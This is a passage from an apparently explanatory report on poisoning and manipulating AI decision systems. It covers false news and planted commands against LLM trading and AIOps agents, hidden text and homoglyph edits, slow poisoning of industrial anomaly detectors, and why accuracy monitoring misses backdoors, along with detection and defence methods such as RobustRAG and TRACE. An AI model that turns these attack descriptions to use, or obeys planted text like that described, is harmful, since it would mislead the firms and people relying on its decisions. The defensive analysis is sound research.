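The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on log entries following fixed templates. Before deploying the agent, the company sends a unique marker through every public input and records where it appears in the telemetry. AIOpsShield then replaces anything in those fields with a neutral label such as "User#12" before the agent sees it. This stopped every attack in their tests and did not noticeably reduce the agents' ability to solve real incidents. The defence depends on finding all the inputs in advance, and it cannot stop an attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools.

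The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends treating telemetry as data, separate from instructions. This is sensible against planted commands but does not go far enough here, because the agents did treat the false explanation as data and still accepted it as true. AIOpsShield instead removes the text. Neither approach would help with B's monitor, where only a number is wrong.

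### False news and false prices

Trading programs were reacting to false reports long before language models existed. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow Jones fell 145 points, about 1%, and recovered within minutes, according to The Trade. KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500. Twitter took 15 minutes to suspend the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), so prices had probably recovered by then.

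A trader interviewed in *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Greene and Zarroli, 2013) attributed the speed of the fall to high-speed trading programs. Some of these programs may never have processed the tweet. A program that tracks only prices might have sold because prices were falling sharply, and those prices accurately reflected what other traders were doing.

Researchers soon studied how to deceive such programs directly. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) found that small changes to the stream of market data could control a trading program's actions. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, achieved a similar effect in a simulated market by placing orders, without tampering with the data feed. This method resembles Weckert's handcart because the orders are real and the exchange records them correctly.

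Language models have made it easier to attack through the news. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a simple trading agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, that uses market data and news to decide whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Their attacker can only post text in public. Across 15 US stocks, false information changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted commands. Two invented reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's confession to inflating revenue, changed it every time. The agent never changed its decision in 150 control runs with nothing added, so chance does not explain the result.

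The comparison with planted commands agrees with the AIOps results, but the 62% should be interpreted with some care. The agent was instructed to act on news and could not look anything up, so it could not have checked a report it doubted. The test also counted any change in the decision as a success, including a change in order size, although 95% of the successes switched the action itself.

The wording of the false reports seems to have mattered as much as their content. When the researchers removed the source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. That test used one stock and five runs per version, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, the agent relies on features that anyone can copy.

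Some of the false information was invented readings of the technical indicators that traders use to judge a stock's direction. These changed the decision in 91% of runs when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. The agent also had the genuine indicators in its context, and the false readings had more effect when these gave no clear signal than when they already supported buying.

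Stronger models did not consistently resist. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks:

| Type of false information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| General claims about market mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Indicator readings | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |

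Most of these cells are based on only 15 runs, so the difference between 0% and 60% for indicator readings may partly reflect the choice of stocks and template. The results still suggest that better reasoning will not solve the problem. Reasoning can reveal that two numbers contradict each other, but nothing in the agent's context contradicted the arrest.

Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the false report's effect, but these were general market news and none disputed it. Like the hot-dog test, the experiment therefore cannot show whether a reliable denial would weaken a false claim. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) found that its false texts about Bitcoin were less effective when the agent could compare them with past market data, which hints that access to reliable information may help.

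An attacker can change a decision without costing the victim money. In a two-month simulation, false good news every day left the agent's account $1,309 better off on average, because the market happened to rise and one stock did very well. A firm that looks for manipulation only after losses would have missed this campaign.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured trading agents' returns over one month of replayed prices for about 100 large US companies. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news, so it did worse with false news than with none. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with false news. Yan and colleagues attribute its steadier performance to its structure rather than an ability to recognise misinformation. It invested only 27% of its capital on average, compared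 with 69% for the first agent, so less of its money was at risk. One month is too short to show which design is safer.

In another test, the same team took over the tool that supplied an agent with prices and news. The agent bought heavily during an invented crash and sold everything the next day during an invented recovery. This attack required access to the trader's own software, which is much harder to get than a social media account.

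Someone can also manipulate an automated decision without falsifying any numbers. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) left competitors' prices unchanged but altered their format or order, or added a sentence about market conditions, before giving them to language models that set prices. Wang and Saxena report that this shifted the prices the models set. They also describe work by Rizvani and colleagues, who replaced letters in one day's headlines with identical-looking ones from other alphabets and added hidden clauses. The changes were invisible to people but lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

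### Detectors that learn from the plant they guard

Factories and water plants use detectors that learn what normal sensor readings look like and raise an alarm when readings deviate from that pattern. Operators retrain the detectors on recent data because equipment ages and recipes change. An attacker who can influence the readings can therefore poison the training data with falsified measurements, so that the detector learns to classify an attack as normal.

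A simple detector shows how this works. Let m be the tank level it considers normal, let it raise an alarm if a reading x is more than d away from m, and let each retraining move m a fraction α of the way towards the latest readings:

new m = m + α × (x − m)

An attacker who keeps x just inside the limit, at m + d, triggers no alarm and raises m by α × d at each retraining. If m starts at 50 cm, d is 5 cm and α is 0.1, the normal level rises by half a centimetre each time. After 50 retrainings, or about seven weeks of daily retraining, it is 75 cm, and the detector will accept a level of 80 cm that would have set off an alarm on the first day. Someone applying the NSA's rule of thumb would classify this slow change as drift.

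Real detectors can be much harder to mislead. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. The detector flags readings that the network reconstructs poorly. The researchers generated poison for ten attacks in SWaT, a widely used set of recordings from a water-treatment test plant, and the detector withstood all ten. This is probably because it learns how the readings from many sensors vary together, whereas the toy version uses only one sensor. If a tank's level rises but the flow into it does not, the reconstruction will be poor even though both readings are within their usual range.

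This is good evidence about one kind of detector and ten attacks, but it does not show that retraining is safe in general. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) treats periodic retraining as an opportunity for an adversary who wants to change the physical process. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) says that researchers have studied poisoning of these detectors much less than attempts to evade them. It adds that existing work concentrates on retraining and does not fully cover poison in the first set of "normal" data, where the detector has no earlier data to compare it with.

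### Improving, gaming and falsifying

Many measurements describe people who know that a score depends on them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between a Jury, which chooses a rule for classifying people, and a Contestant, who learns the rule and may change their data before the Jury applies it. A person with features x chooses new features x′ to make

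benefit of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x to x′

as large as possible. Someone therefore changes their data only if the better decision is worth more than the change costs.

Suppose a support employee solves 44 customer queries a week, and software pays a $200 bonus to anyone who reaches 50. The employee has three ways to get there:

| Way to reach 50 | Queries really solved | Queries in the record | Cost to the employee | Gain after cost |
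|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the product and solve six more | 50 | 50 | $150 | $50 |
| Split six queries into two tickets each | 44 | 50 | $60 | $140 |
| Mark six unsolved queries as solved | 44 | 50 | $10 | $190 |

A support employee who learns the product makes a real improvement, because both the work and the record change. Splitting tickets is gaming, because the extra tickets exist but no extra customer gets help. Marking unsolved queries as solved is falsification. The software receives the same number in every case. Only falsification is clearly data poisoning, but gaming is a form of input shaping if the employee does it to influence the software.

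Without an audit, a purely self-interested employee would falsify the record. An audit adds an expected cost equal to the chance of getting caught, p, multiplied by the penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies this audit risk as the factor missing from the standard model. If the penalty is losing a job worth $5,000 to the employee, falsification gains 190 − 5,000p dollars, so splitting tickets becomes the better choice once p is above 1%. The record is then truthful, but customers are no better off. If the firm also counts customers instead of tickets, splitting no longer works, and solving more queries becomes the employee's best option once p is above 2.8%.

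The firm could try to correct for gaming by raising the target. Each split costs $10 and the bonus is $200, so splitting is worthwhile for anyone within 20 tickets of the target. The firm would have to raise the target to 70 to exclude everyone who really solves fewer than 50. An honest employee who solves 60 would then miss the bonus, while a colleague who solves 55 and splits 15 tickets would get it.

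The original model does not treat real improvement separately from gaming. Its Jury tries to classify people correctly by their original features, so an employee who used to solve 44 queries and learned to solve 50 would still be classified as solving 44. This makes sense for a spam filter, because rewording a message does not make it any less like spam, but it makes less sense for staff, because employers pay bonuses partly to get people to change.

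B faces the same choice with its uptime. It can buy more reliable servers, make sure the one page that the monitor checks stays up, or get someone to relabel an outage, and all three count equally towards automatic renewal.

### How a steered decision confirms itself

A decision based on a false measurement affects which measurements the organisation collects next. When the map falsely shows a street as jammed, drivers avoid it, so the organisation collects less of the phone data that would have shown the street was clear.

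Researchers call the general problem performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data it is meant to predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as one case of it and proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule for strategic classification. An organisation should therefore not expect to design a scoring rule that accounts for every reaction to it.

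Falsely bad measurements tend to go uncorrected for longer than falsely good ones. Suppose B reports 99.93% in January and stops cheating in February, when its true figure is again 99.79%. The average falls to 99.86%, below the threshold, and the manufacturer discovers its mistake. B has to keep falsifying its figures to keep the contract. If B instead lowers the recorded uptime of its rival C just once, from 99.95% to 99.80%, the manufacturer stops ordering from C and therefore stops monitoring it, so no later reading corrects the false one.

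The same thing can happen with staff. If the firm trains a model to screen applicants on the records of its bonus winners, the model will learn the characteristics of employees who split tickets or falsified results. Rejected applicants never work there, so the firm will not find out which of them would have solved more queries.

An assistant can also mistake past decisions for evidence. If it reads that the manufacturer has renewed B's contract three times, it may count each renewal as a separate endorsement, although all three depended on the same faulty monitor. If the firm then fine-tunes the assistant on its purchasing history, the renewals become training examples of good decisions, and B keeps its advantage even after someone repairs the monitor. The manufacturer can interrupt this cycle by occasionally placing a small order with C. This may cost slightly more than buying everything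 from B, but it produces a reading that B's earlier success did not influence.

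## How each type can be detected

Most ways of detecting poisoned data, like the small order with C, depend on something the attacker could not reach, such as a fact, a record or a second instrument. They check for different things, so a document can pass one test and fail another. B's forged audit report is false, but it has no duplicates, contains no commands and looks like any other audit report.

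### Is it false?

Fact-checking compares a claim with evidence from someone other than the person who made it. For example, a buyer can expose the forgery with one call to the auditor. A second instrument can check a measurement in the same way. B's monitor recorded 30 minutes of downtime, but if the manufacturer's own order system logged failed orders during the other 60 minutes of downtime, comparing the two records will reveal the difference.

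Checking claims by phone is slow, so some detectors use a language model to compare the retrieved documents with what the model learned in training. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works less well when the model knows too little about the subject. A model can reject a page that names the wrong mountain as the world's highest, but it knows nothing that would contradict an invented delivery record from a small supplier. These detectors are therefore weakest on obscure subjects, where forgeries already succeed most easily.

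Even a perfect fact-checker would not flag B's ten selected reviews or its copied ones, because they are all true. It would not flag a hidden command either, because a command is neither true nor false.

### Where did it come from?

A cryptographic hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who signed it. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign their original data, that whoever revises the data sign the revision, and that every change go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. An employee who relabelled B's outage as maintenance would then leave a signed record of the change.

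These tools can show where a document came from and whether it has been altered, but not whether its contents are true. If the manufacturer signs supplier documents when they arrive, it will sign B's forged report too, and later checks will show only that the report hasn't changed since then. The auditor's signature would be much more useful, since B cannot produce it. But a missing signature is suspicious only if the auditor normally signs its reports.

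Content credentials are signed notes attached to a photograph, video or other file that record who made it and how they edited it. According to the guidance, this information alone does not show whether the content is "true". For example, B could photograph the one tidy corner of its factory, and the credentials would still be accurate.

The guidance also advises organisations to ask dataset and model providers to certify formally that their products contain no data known to be compromised. A developer who has never noticed a backdoor could honestly give that assurance. The provenance audit that Gyevnár and colleagues gave their research agents went further than a signature check by also comparing the numbers with related datasets.

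### Are these copies?

Identical texts have identical hashes, so exact copies are easy to find. Reworded copies require a measure of similarity. A simple one is

word overlap = number of different words in both texts / number of different words in either text

"B delivered our parts on time" and "B delivered our order on time" contain seven distinct words between them and share five, an overlap of 0.71. "Our parts arrived from B when promised" means the same as the first sentence, but the two share only three of ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.30.

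*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how much rewording poisoned passages affects their detection. For each of 500 questions, a language model wrote six passages supporting the same false answer, once as near-identical copies and once in varied wording. Lee and Kim compared a filter based on word overlap with one based on embeddings, which capture meaning better.

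| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest pairs on the same subject flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not given |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rate is per pair of documents, which makes the middle setting for embeddings a worse compromise than it looks. Twenty reviews form 190 pairs, so among 20 honest reviews a firm should expect three or four false matches at a rate of 1.8%, and about 23 at 12.1%. These errors could also favour B. Twelve complaints about late deliveries are probably more alike than eight favourable reviews that praise different things, so a filter that merges similar texts might reduce twelve real complaints to a few.

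*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for groups instead of pairs. It retrieves more documents than the assistant needs, removes duplicates, clusters the rest by meaning and discards clusters that look suspicious. This reduced the success of several kinds of poisoning with six language models, without extra calls to a model. According to the paper, a few poisoned documents may not form a recognisable cluster, and honest documents that agree closely can look like a coordinated campaign. The method is therefore better suited to B's ten copied reviews than to its one forged report.

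These filters treat agreement as suspicious, whereas the NSA guidance treats it as a reason for trust. Which approach is right depends on who owns the websites, and this cannot be determined from the wording of the texts.

### Is it unusual?

The NSA guidance recommends running an anomaly detector on the data before training and removing the suspicious examples. This should work well on the random tokens in the 250-document study, which don't resemble ordinary text, but less well on the opinions about companies that Graf and colleagues planted, which were ordinary sentences.

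Detection also depends on what the detector compares. Each of the forty small loans that skewed the lender's credit model was normal for a small loan, so a detector that examines loans one at a time will pass them all. If someone thinks to group the loans by broker, the detector may flag a new broker with forty customers and no defaults.

Lee and Kim also tested a filter that flags text a small language model finds too easy to predict, which is often a sign of machine writing. It caught 95.7% of the near-identical groups and 99.0% of the reworded ones. They don't report its false-alarm rate, though, which matters because many honest companies now publish machine-written text.

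*RAGSentinel* (2026) applies the idea to retrieved documents. It passes each one through a separate model and removes those whose internal representations lie far from the others. The paper proves that the filtering works if most of the documents are honest, and reports that attacks rarely succeeded even when the attackers knew how the whole system worked. But it assumes that attackers cannot send their own texts to the separate model to see how it represents them.

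*GuardRAG* removes documents that agree too much. *RAGSentinel* removes documents that differ too much from the rest, which can include honest warnings. For example, if nineteen pages praise B and one former employee reports that B hides its outages, a detector that removes outliers might discard the employee's report, even though it is the page the buyer most needs to read.

**Why monitoring misses backdoors.** Organisations can also look for unusual behaviour in the finished model, usually by tracking its accuracy on a set of test cases. Let t be the share of test cases that contain a backdoor's trigger, a the model's accuracy on cases without it, and b its accuracy on cases with it. Then

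measured accuracy = (1 − t) × a + t × b

Poisoning that damages the model for everyone lowers its accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on 10,000 test cases, the model makes 500 more mistakes. Chance would rarely change the number of mistakes by more than about 50, so the damage is obvious.

If a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, a backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged but may reduce its accuracy on inputs containing the trigger to zero. If no test case contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is still 95%. Even if one case in a test set of 10,000 happened to contain it, the model would make only about one more mistake. The tester could find the backdoor by trying the right phrase, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences.

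A trigger is easier to find if it comes from a known list. In the earlier security-alert example, the insider used a machine name, so the firm could calculate the model's accuracy separately for every machine it owns. A machine on which the model misses every attack would stand out, but only if the test data include attacks on that machine.

### Does it contain a command?

Filters for planted instructions look for wording that addresses a machine instead of a reader. Some search for typical phrases, and others use a model trained on known attacks. The source of a command can also help reveal it. Microsoft, for example, found the 50 memory prompts by examining links in email traffic. Another approach compares the text a person sees on a page with the text the model receives. Any sentence that only the model receives is worth checking, whatever its wording, although legitimate pages also contain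 invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

Filters work poorly on documents that are supposed to contain instructions, such as tender forms and repair manuals. A strict filter will remove some of the legitimate instructions, while a lenient one will let through a planted command that looks like them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) report adaptive tests, in which attackers kept revising their attempts in response to the defence. The attacks broke most of the defences they targeted. The exception in the second study was a check in ordinary program code, outside the model, that examined each response before the user received it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

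That result does not easily apply to purchasing. A program can check whether a response contains a particular password, but "choose supplier B" is sometimes an acceptable answer. To block it only when it is wrong, the program would have to determine whether B is reliable, which is what the buyer was asking. A program could more easily restrict what happens next, for example by holding orders above a certain value until a person approves them.

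A filter for commands also misses false statements because they contain no commands. These statements were the more effective attack on both the repair agents and the trading agent.

### What is missing?

Finding an omission requires a list of what should exist, and the list has to come from someone other than the person who might have removed items. If an independent review site shows that B has 20 reviews and B's file contains ten, the manufacturer knows that ten are missing and can get them from the site. If all ten are complaints, the manufacturer can be fairly sure that they were not left out by accident. Twelve of the 20 reviews are complaints, so if ten reviews had gone missing at random, the chance that all ten would be complaints is about 1 in 2,800.

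Machine records are easier to count because they follow a schedule. A monitor that checks B's system every five minutes should produce 8,640 entries in a 30-day month. If someone deletes the entries for a one-hour outage, only 8,628 remain. Counting does not reveal a change from "failed" to "working", because the total stays the same. The signed ledger does, if the monitor signed the original entry.

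The manufacturer can make a similar list for its own assistant. If the software records the 50 highest-ranked documents and marks the five that the model read, a reviewer can see whether complaints ranked just below the cut-off. The list won't show documents that were never added to the collection.

No such list exists for the open web. Nobody knows how many pages about B there should be, and there is no record of the reviews that customers never wrote. A list also doesn't reveal framing, because a page can put true sentences in a misleading order without leaving anything out.

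### Which source changed the answer?

The tests so far examine the data. Another approach examines the decision, by finding out which source it depended on. The simplest method is to remove one source and ask again:

1. Run the question with all the documents and record the recommendation.
2. Remove one document and run the same question again.
3. Put it back, remove the next one, and continue until every document has been left out once.
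4. Have a person inspect any document whose removal changes the recommendation.

Suppose the assistant has read B's 20 genuine reviews and the forged audit report. The odds that B is reliable are 6.25:1, so it recommends B. Without one favourable review, the odds are still about 3:1. Without the report they are 1:16, and the assistant advises against B. The reviewer therefore has one document to check instead of 21. A genuine report would have had the same effect on the odds, so this method cannot show that the report is forged.

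Running the question with and without a page gives clearer evidence of a hidden command. If B's product page contains only an address and a list of parts, it should hardly affect the odds of B being recommended. If removing the page reverses the recommendation, that suggests the page contains something other than evidence. Software can test each saved memory in the same way.

This test misses copies. Nine copies of a favourable review raise the odds to 32:1, and removing any one of them leaves 16:1, which still produces a recommendation. The test would have to remove all nine together. The collection now holds 29 documents, which form more than 500 million possible subsets, too many for the software to try. It could instead remove all the documents from one owner, or from one cluster of similar texts, at a time.

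This test needs one extra run for each document. For 21 documents that makes 22 runs, or 110 if the firm repeats each one five times because the model's answers vary. That is reasonable before signing a large contract but too slow for everyday questions. A further run with the documents shuffled shows whether their order affects the answer, and one with no documents shows what the model would recommend from training alone. A strongly positive or negative answer about a supplier that few people have written about would be odd, though it would not prove that anyone had poisoned the training data.

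**Tracing influential words.** The detector that Chen and colleagues built, called TRACE, avoids the repeated runs by calculating how sensitive the model is to each word. For a token with embedding xᵢ and a chosen output y,

influence of xᵢ = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which shows how the logarithm of the output's probability would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. The double bars give the size of that change. TRACE uses the formula twice:

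1. It takes "Yes, the answer is:" as the output and finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document. It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question.
2. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several documents, usually three or four.
3. It takes each remaining phrase as the output and finds the three most influential tokens in each document. If any of these also recur in enough documents, it raises an alarm.

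TRACE caught 88.1% of attacks in a balanced setting and raised a false alarm on 13.2% of clean questions, averaged over three models and three collections. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 7.7%. The false-alarm rate rose to 73% when the researchers stopped ignoring punctuation.

TRACE also identified part of the answer the attacker wanted about 90% of the time on two of the collections and more than 70% of the time on the third, which gives an investigator a word to search for.

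Agreement among genuine documents can cause false alarms here too. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised a false alarm 39.2% of the time, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few questions. In the balanced setting, about 40% of all false alarms pointed to the correct answer, so an automatic block would often suppress a well-supported fact.

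TRACE's calculation took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per question on two models and about nine seconds on a third. A rival method that asks a language model to judge the documents took about 5 to 17 seconds. But TRACE requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a firm that rents a closed model over the internet cannot use it on that model.

### Do the sources agree when read separately?

The influence of a single document can also be limited in advance. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a system called RobustRAG that never lets the documents share a context. In its basic form, it works as follows:

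1. The search component retrieves ten documents.
2. The model answers the question ten times, each time from one document, and may reply that it doesn't know.
3. The software counts the answers. If the question has fixed options, the most common one wins.
4. If the answers are free text, the software counts keywords, at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the documents again.

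When a system answers from each page separately and combines the answers by vote, a command hidden in one page can corrupt only that page's answer, so it controls one vote rather than the whole recommendation.

**How many replacements a vote can survive.** Suppose an attacker can replace m of the documents. In the worst case, each replacement takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is certain to hold if

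votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2m

With ten documents and votes of 8 to 2, the lead is 6:

| Documents replaced | Worst possible vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | Holds |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | Holds |
| 2 | 6 to 4 | Holds |
| 3 | 5 to 5 | Tie |

The proof holds whatever the attacker writes. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds documents instead of choosing which ones to replace. The new documents push the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten, and the result is safe if the majority's lead among those that remain is larger than the number added. This can be better for the defender than replacement. For example, if three forged documents push out both dissenting documents and one from the majority, the remaining vote is 7 to 0, which three forgeries cannot overturn.

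With one malicious document among ten, RobustRAG could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions. For questions with short free-text answers, it could guarantee 26–38%, depending on the model, method and question set. The guarantee covers every possible attack, so accuracy was higher against the attacks actually tested. On one set of short-answer questions, the model Mistral-7B was guaranteed to get 38% right and got 72% right under the tested attacks. Attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time in every test with RobustRAG, compared with over 90% in some tests without it.

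Accuracy without an attack hardly changed for most short questions, but the quality of longer texts usually fell somewhat. Answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long. Generating ten answers takes less than ten times as long because each run reads only one short document. The voting arithmetic will be the same for current systems, but the percentages may differ because the experiments used small models from 2023 and at most 100 questions per dataset.

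Tan and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding and propose a method that doesn't need repeated answers. It computes embeddings for small combinations of documents and looks for the tightest group containing more than half of the combinations. If more than half of the combinations are free of poison, the method guarantees a limit on how far poison can shift the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. Ten documents form 45 pairs. If two documents are poisoned, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are, and the guarantee fails. On one collection with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, the method held attack success to 1% with an accuracy of 71%.

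If the assistant reads supplier B's reviews separately and counts each as a vote, 12 oppose B and 8 support it. The forged audit report adds only one vote for B, so the assistant still advises against B by 12 to 9. When the assistant weighed the evidence by its apparent strength, the same report raised the probability that B was reliable to 86%. But the vote would also count a genuine audit as no more than one customer's opinion.

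A vote of 12 to 8 has a lead of 4, so replacing one majority source doesn't change the result, but replacing two produces a tie. Voting protects least when honest sources disagree, and buyers often need help with those cases.

Copies defeat the method. Adding nine copies of a favourable review changes the vote from 8 to 12 against B to 17 to 12 in B's favour. If the assistant reads only five documents and all five are copies, the vote is 5 to 0. By the formula, that result would survive two replacements, although every vote comes from the same customer.

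A one-sided collection produces an even more misleading guarantee. If B's complaints never reach the database, the vote is 8 to 0 and survives three replacements, while the vote from the honest record survives only one. The guarantee measures how hard it would be to change the result from now on, not whether someone has already shaped the collection. RobustRAG's guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten documents are malicious. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) states more generally that no method can guarantee a correct answer once most of the documents are poisoned, unless it has an outside source of truth.

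Voting has three other limits. Some questions need several documents at once. One file may contain the delivery deadline and another the delivery date, and neither alone shows that B was late. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this. (Separate reading does have the advantage that a model cannot combine two true fragments into a false story.)

A vote also protects a single answer better than a shortlist. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), a paper on defending the search step, explains that the usual guarantees apply to a single decision, while a search returns several documents, and a malicious document can be among them without ranking first. Returning only the top document would restore the guarantee but could make the system much less useful.

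Finally, every vote comes from the same model, so if poisoned training has given it a preference for B, that preference affects all ten answers. The NSA guidance suggests combining several distinct models so that poison affects only some of them. This should help if the models' developers used different data, but many developers draw on the same web archives.

### When poisoned documents are rare

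A detector that performs well in tests can be nearly useless on a large collection with few poisoned documents. Suppose a firm has 1,000,000 documents, 50 of them poisoned, and its detector catches 95% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 48 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 200 flagged documents would be poisoned.

| | Documents | Flagged |
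|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 50 | 47.5 |
| Clean | 999,950 | 9,999.5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,047 |

Only 47.5 of the 10,047 flagged documents, or 0.47%, are poisoned. At five minutes per document, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 21,000.

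Chen and colleagues warn that false alarms will outnumber real detections when attacks are rare, and they recommend TRACE only as a first screening step. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, their balanced setting would produce about 150 false alarms for every attack it caught. This problem is easy to miss in laboratory tests because they often use about as many attacked questions as clean ones.

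A second detector with the same error rates would leave about 45 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones flagged, so 31% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two methods that both react to agreement between documents would tend to flag the same clean documents, so the second would remove few of the first one's false alarms.

Checking fewer documents may be more effective. Suppose the manufacturer runs the original detector only on the 200 documents about B before it signs a contract, and four of them are forged. On average, the detector will flag about 3.8 forgeries and two genuine documents. Roughly two thirds of the flagged documents are therefore forged, and a buyer can check all six in half an hour.

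Developers of large models can also delete everything the detector flags. Losing 1% of a training set may do little harm, although the deleted documents could include much of the honest text on a rare subject. Deletion doesn't make the training set safe, because an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive a filter with 95% recall can plant 5,000.

### Matching the tests to the types

In the table, "yes" means the test can expose that type of poisoning if the stated requirement is met. "Partly" means the test catches some cases, limits the effect or shows where to look.

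| Test | What it needs | Training poisoning | Forgery | Repetition | Selection and framing | Planted instruction | Falsified measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it false? | Independent evidence | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Where did it come from? | Signatures or records from a trusted party | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Are these copies? | The texts to compare | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
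| Is it unusual? | A reliable record of what is normal | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Does it contain a command? | The text as the model receives it | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| What is missing? | An independent list of what should exist | No | No | No | Yes, for omissions | No | Partly, for deleted readings |
| Does removing one source change the answer? | One extra run per source | No | Partly | Only if all copies go together | No | Yes | Partly |
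| Which words drove the answer? | Access to the model's calculations | No | Partly, if several forgeries agree | Partly | No | Not tested | No |
| Do the sources agree when read separately? | A majority of honest, independent sources | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly, with several instruments |

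## How the harms differ

A forged report that passes every test can end up in an assistant's answer. It causes harm only when a person acts on that answer, or when software does so without human approval.

### From the answer to the decision

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant recommends B for a two-year contract. A buyer reads the answer and writes a proposal, the head of purchasing approves it, and the firm signs. A month later the firm cancels its orders with C, and C sells the machine it used to fill them. Before the firm signs, anyone involved can stop the mistake at almost no cost. Afterwards the firm would have to pay a penalty to leave the contract, and once C has sold the machine, the firm may be unable to go back to C.

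A second approval does not always add a second check. If the buyer's proposal repeats the assistant's summary, and the head of purchasing reads only the proposal, she has no more evidence than the buyer had. Her approval protects the firm only if she reads the reviews herself or has information the assistant lacked, such as how often B was late last year.

Recruiters can often ignore the software completely. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a system that lets recruiters decide for each job whether to look at its recommendations. Those who look then assess the suggested candidates and search the database by hand for more. Poisoned recommendations would have no effect on the jobs where recruiters skip them, and the manual search can still find candidates the system overlooked.

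When a shopping agent pays for what it picks, no person reads its recommendation before the purchase. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment called ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording produced large and predictable shifts in agents' choices. A human buyer can still reject a recommendation, and *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a chat log does not show that anyone bought the product. Attack success rates mostly count outputs, so where a person still decides, they overstate the share of decisions an attack would change.

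### How often people follow bad advice

Several recent experiments measured how people respond to biased or wrong advice. The researchers put the faults into the advice directly rather than by poisoning data, but a decision-maker would face much the same advice after a successful attack.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the US four minutes to shortlist three of five candidates for a job. Two White candidates and two who were Black, Asian or Hispanic were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Over 1,526 usable trials, people without AI advice favoured the White candidates about 49% of the time for high-status jobs. That figure rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. In some conditions, even people who rated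 the advice as poor moved towards it.

The candidates were equally good, so participants had no strong reason to reject the advice. The experiment therefore shows that advice can decide a close choice, but not that it would get an unqualified person hired. The participants were also online volunteers paid for about 25 minutes' work, and professional recruiters might behave differently.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied a small but real purchase. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the titles were sponsored.

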